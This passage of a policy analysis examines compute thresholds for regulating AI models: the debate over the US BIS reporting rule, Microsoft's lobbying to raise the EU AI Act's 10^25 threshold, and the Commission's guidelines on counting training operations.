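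Supporters of regulation also differed over the technical criteria. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) accepted computing power as "an interim and evolving threshold". In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024), Chaudhry proposed a national registry of large collections of advanced chips on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. He based the registry on the order's cluster definition, with the original 100 gigabits per second, but suggested in a footnote that 10^19 operations per second might be a better limit than 10^20. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of the smaller size could train a reportable model, using 10^26 operations, in roughly one quarter, but the higher limit would leave the cluster itself unreported.

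Most of the industry's objections concerned the work of reporting. SIIA and CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and both considered the estimate of 333 hours too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked for annual reports and did not discuss the threshold. The Chamber's members expected each report to require work from engineers, testers, lawyers and the business teams that forecast demand for computing. CCIA and the Chamber also asked BIS to exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests because they would contain sensitive information, while SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether it would do so.

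Two of the developers most likely to be covered took a similar position. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, secure handling of the data and changes to some definitions. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, which made a legal duty easier to accept.

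### The case for early reporting and the case against it

Supporters valued the rule mainly because the government would learn about a model before its release. Because the quarterly notices looked six months ahead, one could reach BIS before training began. Bullock added that voluntary promises let companies decide what to disclose and when, whereas the rule would be enforceable, with possible civil and criminal penalties. BIS would also gain experience in interpreting safety information, which it would need if Congress later passed stricter laws.

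Some supporters doubted that even quarterly reports would be fast enough. Chaudhry argued that important capabilities could emerge within days and asked for reports of unforeseen behaviour within a week of its discovery. MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, also requested extra reports on unexpected developments in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024). It proposed linking the normal reporting interval to the typical length of a large training run.

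Critics mainly argued that the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. An Associated Press report, republished by KSL as *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, quoted Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research division of the AI company Cohere. She saw "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, thought the metric had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. He also noted that a widely used small model could affect society more than a large experimental one.

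Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, conceded in the same report that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted. He still considered compute the best measure available and thought its flaws a poor reason to do nothing. His case is stronger for a reporting duty than for a ban or a licence, because if the threshold covers a harmless model, the company only loses some staff time and the government receives an unneeded report. Omaar's performance thresholds would avoid some of these errors, but they cannot identify a model that a company only plans to train. Regulators could use compute to decide whom to question early and test results to decide what to do next, but BIS would still receive no notice of dangerous models below 10^26.

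### The campaign against the order

Other opponents rejected the whole approach. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, asked on a podcast in the summer of 2024 what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 operations. He objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" and thought regulators were wrong to expect that only a handful of big companies would build the most capable models. Although he named 10^26, his argument would apply to any compute threshold. He also overstated the order's effect, since a company could train above 10^26 as long as it reported doing so.

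On the day Biden signed the order, NetChoice, a trade association whose members include large internet companies, called it red tape that would keep new competitors out of the market. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the reporting rule. It argued that AI was not an emergency and that the requirements would deter innovation and put companies' confidential information at risk. It did not ask for a higher threshold, which would have left the government's use of emergency powers in place.

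Republican politicians took up the same themes. Donald Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel the order on his first day in office. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, claiming that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The platform's short passage on AI did not mention compute or reporting. The order also covered civil rights, employment, privacy and the government's own use of AI, so many opponents had reasons to reject it unrelated to the 10^26 threshold.

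In October 2024 Bullock still expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon, unless the next administration changed course. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That day he signed Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Order 14110 and dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing on a later order that relies on voluntary reviews, confirms the rescinding order's date and number.

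Some papers wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. That order told officials to review the policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Order 14110, and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. The revocation itself immediately removed the instruction to collect reports, but measures that agencies had already adopted needed separate decisions.

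### The AI Diffusion rule

The 10^26 threshold remained in federal regulation after the revocation. The Biden administration had published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export-control rule based on a different statute, in its last week. Most of the rule concerned sales of advanced AI chips, with limits that varied by country group. It also placed the weights of the most powerful models, identified as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, under export control for the first time. Models with openly published weights were exempt.

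Crossing the 10^26 threshold had much more serious consequences under the Diffusion rule than under Order 14110. The order had required companies to send information to the government, while the rule could require them to get a licence before sending a model's weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Yet the public dispute centred on the rule's limits on chip sales. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and other technology companies objected to these limits, and several governments resented their countries' place in the lower tiers.

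Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. The department complained of burdensome requirements, harm to American innovation and damage to relations with the countries in the lower tiers, but it did not present the withdrawal as a correction of the 10^26 figure. The withdrawal also covered the control on model weights.

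### Whether companies ever reported

No company filed a quarterly report under the proposed rule, because it never took effect. But companies did give the government information under the order. In the September proposal, BIS stated that it had collected information through the January 2024 survey and referred to companies that had completed it. BIS had chosen companies that were developing or planning relevant models, so a completed survey does not prove that a company had trained a model above 10^26.

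The answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, and BIS did not publish a list of respondents or models. Its estimate of zero to 15 companies allowed for the possibility that no company had crossed either the model or the cluster threshold by September 2024. Some companies may have reported plans for larger models, since the order covered both planned and completed training. The public record therefore shows that companies reported under the order, but not that any reported a model because it had passed 10^26 operations.

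The American dispute was mainly about whether the government should have such a rule and how much work companies should have to do to comply. Critics of compute as a metric wanted a different one, and companies asked for fewer reports and more secrecy, but neither group campaigned for a different number of operations. This counts against the idea that when a rule applies automatically, the political fight moves to how its number is defined. The industry's requests for a standard counting method and a narrower definition of training fit that idea better, but they were a small part of what it asked for.

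The companies had little reason to fight over the level of the threshold. It exceeded the training compute of nearly every model in use, the order only required companies to report, and the Secretary of Commerce could change the criteria later. The order's political opponents had less to gain from a higher threshold than from revocation, which required only a new president's signature.

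## Lobbying papers and government positions: the campaign to move the EU number

In spring 2025 Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said that developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the 10^25 threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a model could reach frontier capabilities with less computation. He added that the threshold should change over time, as the AI Act foresees, and that benchmarks and capability indicators should supplement it. He did not say whether the number should go up or down. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported his statement.

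The two developments argue for opposite changes. If many ordinary models exceed 10^25 operations, the presumption of systemic risk covers more than the few leading models that the Commission had in mind in 2023, and the threshold should rise. If a model below 10^25 can match the leaders, the presumption misses models that it ought to cover, and the threshold should fall. Two invented models show why no single number can correct both errors:

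| Threshold | Ordinary model, 3 × 10^25 operations | Leading model, 5 × 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Presumption applies | Presumption applies |
| 10^25 (current) | Presumption applies | No presumption |
| 10^26 | No presumption | No presumption |

The presumption should apply to the leading model but not the ordinary one. The ordinary model used more computation, however, so any threshold that covers the leading model also covers the ordinary one.

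The Commission can also designate an efficient model individually, even if it falls below the threshold. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider DeepSeek for designation whether or not it met the threshold. The Commission's preliminary guidance on AI agents states that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating it. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold and still designate a dangerous model below it.

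But a move to 10^26 would also shift the burden of proof from the provider to the Commission for every model between 10^25 and 10^26. The Commission would first have to find out about these models, because without the presumption their providers would no longer have to notify it early.

The political climate favoured raising the threshold. Pinsent Masons pointed to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which had cited the Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models as an example of regulation that holds back innovation. US vice-president JD Vance had called the EU's approach paralysing, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised to "cut red tape" for AI. The firm concluded that raising the threshold would fit this policy, while lowering it would mean acknowledging what DeepSeek had done.

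### Microsoft's request for 10^26

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, one company's three-page paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for a delegated act that would raise the threshold to 10^26 operations. The company wanted the change "in the near term", ideally before 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin to apply.

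The paper names no author, but Lobbyregister's record of the lobbying project, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists it as entry SG2506230035 and attributes it to Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary. Microsoft sent it to the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy on 23 June 2025. The company probably first wrote at least part of the text for the Commission, since the paper reproduces and answers a question from its consultation on guidelines for general-purpose models.

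Microsoft argued for the higher figure in two sentences. The company considered 10^25 too blunt because that threshold risked covering a broader range of less capable models than the Act had originally intended. The argument is weak if the Act was meant to cover models as powerful as the leading ones of 2023, because a threshold of 10^26 would exclude models trained on the scale of GPT-4, which led the field when the negotiators settled the number.

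Microsoft has a stronger case if the threshold was meant to cover whichever models lead at a given time. Recital 111 requires a model to match the most advanced ones, and by the summer of 2025 a model equal to GPT-4 no longer did. The recital supports some increase, but not 10^26 in particular. Microsoft's paper contains no evidence about models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and no explanation of why the threshold should rise tenfold instead of, say, threefold. The proposed figure matched those in the Spanish presidency's November 2023 draft and the revoked American order.

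The timetable was unrealistic because the paper reached the ministry only 40 days before 2 August, and the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act. To meet the date, the Commission would have had to adopt the act almost at once and persuade both institutions to waive the rest of the objection period.

A single increase would also have given only temporary relief. If the computation used for training grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold increase in the threshold lasts for t years before models stand where they stood in relation to the old one:

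t = log 10 / log g

Training compute for leading models would catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 1.7 years if it grew fourfold each year, or about 3.3 years if it doubled each year. Anyone who wanted the threshold to keep covering only a few leading models would therefore have to ask for another increase within a few years, or for a threshold that adjusts automatically.

### Compute or capabilities

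Microsoft called training compute an imperfect proxy but preferred it to the alternatives, because the quality of training data matters more than its volume and the amount invested in a model is an even more remote indicator of its capabilities. Providers would have to track their compute anyway, for instance to calculate energy consumption. BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, was more critical, complaining in May that the draft guidelines' reliance on a rigid compute threshold created legal uncertainty and could misidentify the companies the law covers.

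In the longer term, Microsoft wanted to use capability evaluations, which test directly what a model can do, and it proposed allowing them immediately as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. It wrote in the paper's summary that benchmarks do not yet offer enough legal certainty to replace compute, because models soon reach the top scores, new tests displace old ones and no standard approach exists. Later in the paper, it described capability evaluations as more reliable and future-proof than indirect proxies. Both claims can be true if the tests improve, but the first is a reason for caution about using them now.

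The paper calls the alternative test optional but does not specify who would choose between the two tests. If the provider could choose, it would pick whichever kept its model out of the top tier, so the alternative could only reduce the number of models covered. It would not help cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's, because the developer would have no reason to volunteer for a capability test.

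Microsoft's comments on the third draft of the code of practice show that changing the metric would not end arguments about definitions. The draft spared signatories from repeating the full safety process for a "safely derived model", a modified version of a model that had already been through it. One condition was that the modified version should score no higher than the original, within a negligible margin, on all state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capability. Microsoft wanted this condition to apply only to a majority of relevant benchmark categories.

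The paper suggested six categories: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long inputs, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. If all six counted, a majority would be four, so a modified model could clearly outperform the original in autonomy and software engineering, the two categories closest to cyberattacks, and still meet the benchmark condition. The draft code had other safeguards, including requirements that the modification not aim to increase general capabilities and that the provider foresee no new systemic risks. Still, a case could depend on the choice between "all benchmarks" and "a majority of categories" as much as on the choice between 10^25 and 10^26.

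The paper's summary contains nine recommendations. Four concern the metric, its level or what counts towards it: keeping compute for now, the capability alternative, the increase to 10^26, and leaving out the computation used to generate artificial training data. The other five concern paperwork for new model versions, the responsibilities of companies that host other developers' models, a grace period for the code, and two definitions in the exemption for open-source models. The threshold and its definition took up a much larger share of Microsoft's list than of the American comments on the proposed reporting rule.

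The large developers also differed on open source. Microsoft wanted the Commission to clarify that restrictive licences, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4, do not meet the Act's definition of open source. Meta would then have lost an exemption that Microsoft wanted developers with more permissive licences to keep.

### France and Germany

By the summer of 2025, France and Germany had also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the regulatory burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article for the regulatory news service MLex. This journalist's report is weaker evidence of their position than a published demand such as Microsoft's.

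The two governments' aim had changed little since November 2023, but they were now asking for something different. During the negotiations, they had tried to keep binding duties for foundation models out of the Act. Once the Act was law, removing those duties would have required new legislation, while the Commission could change the threshold by itself. The governments' shift from opposing the rule to contesting its number is the clearest support so far for the idea that when a rule applies automatically, the political fight moves to how its trigger is defined.

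A higher threshold also mattered more to European developers in 2025 than in 2023, when their training runs were well below 10^25 FLOP. As training runs grew across the field, any company that kept up came closer to the threshold.

The same increase would also have helped American companies, because any of their models between 10^25 and 10^26 would have escaped the stricter rules too. This is one reason Microsoft and two governments that wanted to protect its competitors could all ask for a higher threshold. European challengers would have gained the advantage Kersti Kaljulaid had hoped for from tiered rules only while their models stayed below 10^26 and American models were above it.

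The Future Society estimated in 2023 that compliance would add well under one per cent to the investment in a model of this size. Supporters of the existing threshold could cite this estimate in response to the argument about burdens, though it concerned a text that never became law, and a young company may have more trouble sparing staff for compliance than the percentage suggests.

### Demands and influence

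Microsoft's paper reached the German ministry five weeks before Bertuzzi reported Germany's position, but this timing is poor evidence that the company persuaded the government. Germany had resisted duties for foundation models since 2023, and its reported reason, relief for local firms, is not one Microsoft gave. The register shows only what Microsoft asked for, whom it asked and when. It contains no reply from the ministry and no sign of what officials thought of the paper.

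Lobbyregister shows a sustained effort by Microsoft, which sent the economics ministry six papers on the AI Act between December 2024 and June 2025. The project's description gives aims such as a risk-based approach, a sensible division of responsibilities between companies that build AI and those that use it, and clear definitions of the law's scope. It does not mention the threshold or the request for 10^26.

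Showing influence would require other evidence, such as internal ministry papers or a change in the government's position that followed Microsoft's reasoning. The outcome shows no sign of influence, since the Commission had not adopted Microsoft's figure by the date the company proposed, and the Act still contained 10^25 a year later.

### The experts' case for a revision

Some people who wanted a new threshold did not want a weaker law. Bertuzzi reported that Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. Bengio had called for binding requirements on foundation models in 2023, so his support for a revision is not evidence that he supported the Franco-German position. Bertuzzi did not say whether the experts wanted a higher or lower number.

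The Act already lets a company rebut the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, but the Article 52 procedure is hard to use, so the experts presumably had an easier one in mind. A company gains little from the right to rebut if it has to invest in compliance while it waits for a reply.

If providers have no way to rebut the classification, every harmless model above the threshold carries the full duties, which is a reason to set the number high. An easier rebuttal would weaken that reason, because harmless models could leave the top tier quickly. The regulator could then set a lower threshold and release the models it didn't need to cover. But the AI Office would have to judge each case, which would be manageable for a handful of models and much harder for dozens, and a provider with many lawyers would be better placed to win than a small one. The rule would also lose some of the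 certainty that had made a number attractive.

### Parliament's negotiators and the duties above the line

The members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act focused on which risks providers had to assess, rather than on the compute threshold. While the code of practice was still in draft, Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and other former negotiators, from the centre-right to the Greens, protested to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen about its list of risks. Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency, joined them. The draft made it voluntary for providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators said they had never intended these assessments to be voluntary.

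The negotiators thought the drafters of the code had wrongly narrowed the list of risks by applying the capability test for entry to the top tier. They argued that the compute presumption and designation decide only whether a model belongs in that tier. Once a model is in it, the provider must assess every kind of systemic risk that the law names, including risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

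They described the 10^25 presumption as one of the Act's two routes into the top tier and did not ask for a different figure. They were concerned that a provider could exceed the threshold and still avoid much of the work, because the draft code would have released every provider from some of the additional duties. A higher threshold would have removed all of those duties, but only for some providers.

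This dispute counts against the idea that fights over automatic rules become fights over their definitions. People with more direct authority over the Act than Microsoft contested the scope of the duties while the number was also in dispute. The dispute over scope arose because the Act left the details of those duties to a code that was still being written. Opponents can try to change any part of a rule that is still unsettled, and in 2025 the code was at least as unsettled as the threshold.

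### A review without a decision

The Commission accepted early that the threshold needed attention. In March 2025 it announced that the AI Office would clarify how it classifies models with systemic risk, drawing on work by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. According to the European Commission (2025), the centre coordinated experts from around the world between September 2024 and June 2025. They produced six reports, including one on training compute thresholds under the Act, and the work informed the guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission presented the series in October 2025.

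In July Bertuzzi had reported that the Commission planned to brief the member states on an update at the 18 September 2025 meeting of the European AI Board, where their representatives sit. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider plan to simplify the EU's digital laws.

The legal procedure may be one reason for that preference. Parliament and the Council can only accept or block a delegated act, but in a legislative package they could have changed the number and traded it against other provisions. Using a delegated act kept the Commission in control of the number and could also have been faster.

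The briefing did not lead to a commitment. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026 that the Commission had still not promised an update, although experts and governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* listed the Commission's priorities for 2026, which included procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing new systems) and the AI Office's market surveillance. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*, the AI Office meanwhile published answers to frequent questions, including how the existing compute threshold relates to the classification of systemic risk.

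The Commission has not publicly explained the delay. The conflict that Regnier described is a plausible reason, because raising the threshold would invite the objection that DeepSeek had already made the old one too high, while lowering it would contradict the Commission's promise to cut burdens. A lack of technical advice is an unlikely reason, since the experts had finished their work by June 2025. Bertuzzi also pointed to the tension between a rule that adapts to the technology and one that companies can rely on.

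Leaving the threshold unchanged had much the same effect as gradually lowering it, because it covered more models as training runs grew. Those who wanted broad coverage therefore benefited from the delay without having to win an argument, while those who wanted relief for local firms had to keep asking for it.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed its simplification package for AI, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Its main measures were a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, lighter paperwork for medium-sized companies and a larger supervisory role for the AI Office. The Commission did not announce an update to the compute threshold. In the explanatory memorandum, it described the amendments as technical and gave this as a reason for not preparing an impact assessment. A tenfold change in the threshold would have been hard to describe as technical,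 because it would have changed which developers carry the Act's heaviest duties for models.

Member states could have brought up the threshold themselves during the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written comments that 21 governments submitted in February. Seven of them began with general remarks, none of which concerned the threshold. Denmark wanted to concentrate on extending deadlines, Ireland asked for fixed dates, and Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia discussed a proposed ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

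Germany's general remarks did not mention the threshold, but this does not prove that Germany had dropped its demand. The remarks were preliminary and referred to a position paper of October 2025 and comments of January 2026. France sent comments but no general remarks.

The governments also had little time to take up new subjects. The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026 unless the package took effect first. Finland warned that additions such as new prohibitions would complicate the talks and push adoption closer to that date. Debating the 10^25 threshold would have carried the same risk, and the Commission could settle the number separately.

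Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 6 May 2026, and the ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the final regulation's number as 2026/1744 and its date as 8 July. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the later deadlines, the ban on non-consensual sexual images and the more centralised enforcement. Article 51 is unchanged in the Commission's consolidated text.

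The legislative route took more than seven months from proposal to adoption. The Commission could have completed a delegated act in that time, even allowing for the three-month objection period. Keeping the threshold out of the package left the Commission free to act sooner, but it did not do so.

### Enforcement at the old threshold

The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). On 29 August, the AI Office used its new powers to issue two sets of formal information requests (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

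The first set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. That duty applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, so a higher threshold would not change it. The threshold matters for the evaluation and security duties in Article 55, where a provider just above it now risks an investigation and a fine.

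Enforcement makes raising the threshold more valuable to those who want it raised, but it also gives the Commission a reason to hesitate. A late increase would benefit companies that waited over competitors that have already paid for much of the work of preparing for the duties at 10^25.

No delegated act had changed the threshold as of the July 2026 consolidated text, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early October. Even if it adopted an act in October, the three-month objection period would normally run into January 2027, so the threshold could change before the end of 2026 only if Parliament and the Council both declared early that they would not object.

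## Counting rules: which operations are added up, and for whom

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act gives only a few examples of which operations count towards the 10^25 threshold, so the Act leaves many cases open. For example, if a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 to generate artificial training data, the model exceeds the threshold only if the second amount counts. In July 2025 the Commission settled much of what counts, without changing the threshold itself.

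The AI Office gave its first answers on 22 April 2025 in a draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), and allowed companies, researchers, campaigners and public authorities a month to comment. The final text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), followed on 18 July, about two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it can amend them without the three-month objection period that a new threshold would require.

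Microsoft set out its demands on several of these rules in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the lobbying paper that also asked for 10^26. The Commission met some of them:

| Rule | Draft, April 2025 | Microsoft's request | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that a model is general-purpose | More than 10^22; generates text or images | Capability tests as an optional alternative | More than 10^23; generates language, or images or video from text |
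| Estimating compute | Two methods; approximations valid if they change the result by less than 5% | Freedom to use any robust method and explain it | Any method, within a 30% margin |
| Synthetic data | Counts | Should not count | Counts unless publicly accessible |
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts; a large modification creates a new model | No paperwork for minor versions | Counts; always the same model, with updated paperwork |
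| Modifying another company's model | One third of a fixed threshold, or a combined total above 10^25 | Drop the combined total | One third of the original model's compute |

A match between a Microsoft request and the final text does not prove that Microsoft caused the change. Others responded too, including a German research institute, according to FIZ Karlsruhe's *Regulation of universal AI models* (2025). The Commission also had advice from its Joint Research Centre.

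### The lower threshold: 10^22 or 10^23

The Act sets no compute threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should qualify, but it does not define that amount. The AI Office therefore looked at how much computation developers typically used for models of about that size. Its four examples ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 operations, and it proposed a threshold of 10^22.

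In July the European Commission used eight example models, seven of them at 10^23 or above, and raised the threshold to 10^23. It explained in a footnote that academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the earlier examples purely for research. It considered such models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The tenfold increase therefore came from choosing different examples, not from new evidence about what models of this size can do.

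One language model appears in both lists. It has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. That is well above the draft's threshold, so the AI Office would have presumed the model to be general-purpose under the draft. It is 25% below the July threshold, although the model has almost four times as many parameters as Recital 98 mentions.

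The Commission can still treat such a model as general-purpose if it is exceptionally capable for its compute. Conversely, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, because its range of tasks is too narrow. These exceptions leave some room for the capability assessments that Microsoft wanted, but the Commission kept compute as the main test and said only that it might consider benchmarks in future.

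### Estimating the total

Providers can estimate training compute from a model's size and the number of training tokens, or from the hardware they used:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds for which they run, H the maximum number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U the share of that maximum that the chips achieve in practice. U is often the least certain of the four. Both texts include an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, on chips with a maximum of about 3 × 10^14 operations per second. The AI Office assumed a utilisation of 56% and arrived at 1.2 × 10^23. The Commission later assumed 50%:

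200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

One assumption lowered the total by about a tenth. Microsoft complained that no standard method existed. It asked the AI Office to support international work on one and to let companies rely on robust estimates in the meantime. The year before, American trade associations had asked the US government for a common method. The Commission instead lets providers use any method, provided they document their assumptions and the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%.

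With a margin of 30%, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so it could be above the systemic-risk threshold without knowing it. A provider that notifies the Commission must give its total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, which is more precision than an estimate with that margin can support.

In Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, the technology lawyer Wouter Seinen questioned how the Commission would audit such figures. He also thought the metric broke with Europe's tradition of technology-neutral law, since counting floating-point operations would make little sense for a model trained on a quantum computer. Auditing is the more immediate concern. The wider margin makes it harder to show that a provider has undercounted, although the documented assumptions at least give the Commission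 something to check.

Under both texts, every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of the numbers involved. A developer that switches to less precise arithmetic, which is faster on many chips, therefore does not lower its total.

### Synthetic data and distillation

The draft counted the computation used to generate synthetic data and allowed providers to make reasonable estimates when they had obtained the data from someone else. Microsoft asked the AI Office to drop this requirement. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset, so the computation used to generate the data has no direct connection with what ends up in training. It also argued that separating out the computation behind the parts they do use is technically infeasible.

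The Commission agreed to leave publicly accessible synthetic data out of the count, because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public material. It kept the requirement for all other synthetic data and clarified that discarded data counts too. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100, since it needed them all to find the ten. This partly answers Microsoft's practical objection, because the developer no longer has to work out which computation produced the samples it kept.

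The treatment of discarded data can make a large difference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the generating model is the same size as the one in training, and the developer keeps one token in ten, the count for each token it keeps is:

- 6 operations per parameter if generation does not count;
- 6 + 2 = 8 if only the generation of kept tokens counts;
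- 6 + (10 × 2) = 26 if the generation of discarded tokens counts too.

For this data, the July rule gives more than four times the total that Microsoft's rule would have. The effect on the whole model's total is smaller when most of its training data is not synthetic. The Commission could hardly have adopted Microsoft's rule in full, because Recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

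Providers count the computation used to generate synthetic data only towards the 10^25 threshold, which covers all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Towards 10^23, they count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. The Commission exempts some computation from the 10^25 count: safety tests, experiments that only inform the researchers, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers.

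It also excludes the parent model's training from the student model's total in distillation, a technique in which the student learns from the parent's outputs. The total does include the computation used to generate those outputs if they are not public.

The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring a distilled model's compute count to take the original model's training compute into account, but the Commission's list of exemptions contradicts this. The firm may have been thinking of another passage, which treats a provider's later development of its own model, including by distillation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under that passage, a provider's distilled version of its own systemic-risk model could keep that classification, while a model that another company distilled from it would have a separate count. The Commission does not explain how the two passages fit together.

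### A developer's own fine-tuning

Fine-tuning by the original developer counts under both texts, but the draft treated a developer's modification as a new model if it used more than a third of the relevant threshold. The Commission dropped this distinction. It treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, and everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model.

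Later training therefore counts toward a model's total. A provider that has trained a model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations and later adds 2 × 10^23 must notify the Commission, because the total has passed 10^25. Providers must monitor their totals even after release. However, Recital 111 refers to enhancing a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", which gives a provider some grounds to argue that training after release should not count.

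The Commission also broadened the compute estimate it asks providers to make before starting the main training run, from pre-training compute in the draft to the whole cumulative total in the guidelines. Microsoft had wanted to avoid updating its technical documentation for every minor version, arguing that having to do so could discourage safety improvements. The Commission still requires providers to keep the documentation up to date throughout a model's life.

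### Companies that modify another company's model

The AI Office proposed to treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification used more than a third of a fixed compute threshold. For the ordinary duties, the cutoff was a third of 10^22 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^21. If the original model already posed systemic risk, the heavier duties would apply to modifications above a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

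The draft had a further rule for original models below 10^25. The modifier would add its own operations to those of the original developer, and if the total exceeded 10^25, it would become the provider of a systemic-risk model. For a modification of 2 × 10^23 operations to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24, the calculation is:

9.9 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^23 = 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP

The modifier would have contributed about 2% of the training but would have had to assess the whole model's systemic risks. The AI Office justified this by pointing out that the original developer was below the threshold and so would not have assessed those risks.

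Microsoft asked for the rule to be removed. It argued that a small company could become subject to the heaviest duties by making a minor change that was unlikely to increase the risk, and that developers might avoid small safety improvements to stay under the threshold. Microsoft also objected that modifiers might not know how much compute the original developer had used. The draft had partly addressed this last objection by applying the rule only to modifiers that knew the figure or could reasonably be expected to know it.

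In the final guidelines, the European Commission dropped the combined total for independent modifiers and set the general test at a third of the original model's own compute, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations in this example. A modification of 2 × 10^23 is far below that, so the modifier normally has no provider duties. The original developer's model is still at 9.9 × 10^24, so neither company has systemic-risk duties under the presumption, even though the modified model took more than 10^25 operations to train.

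The original developer's total would have crossed the threshold if it had made the same modification itself or hired the other company to make it. The outcome depends on who performs the operations, and the Commission decides case by case whether a company is acting independently. Control over the model's weights may matter, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service.

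The new rule raised the bar for modifiers in almost every case. The amounts below are the operations a modifier could spend before taking on duties, assuming that it knows the original model's compute:

| Original model's compute | Draft: ordinary duties | Draft: systemic-risk duties | Guidelines: any provider duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
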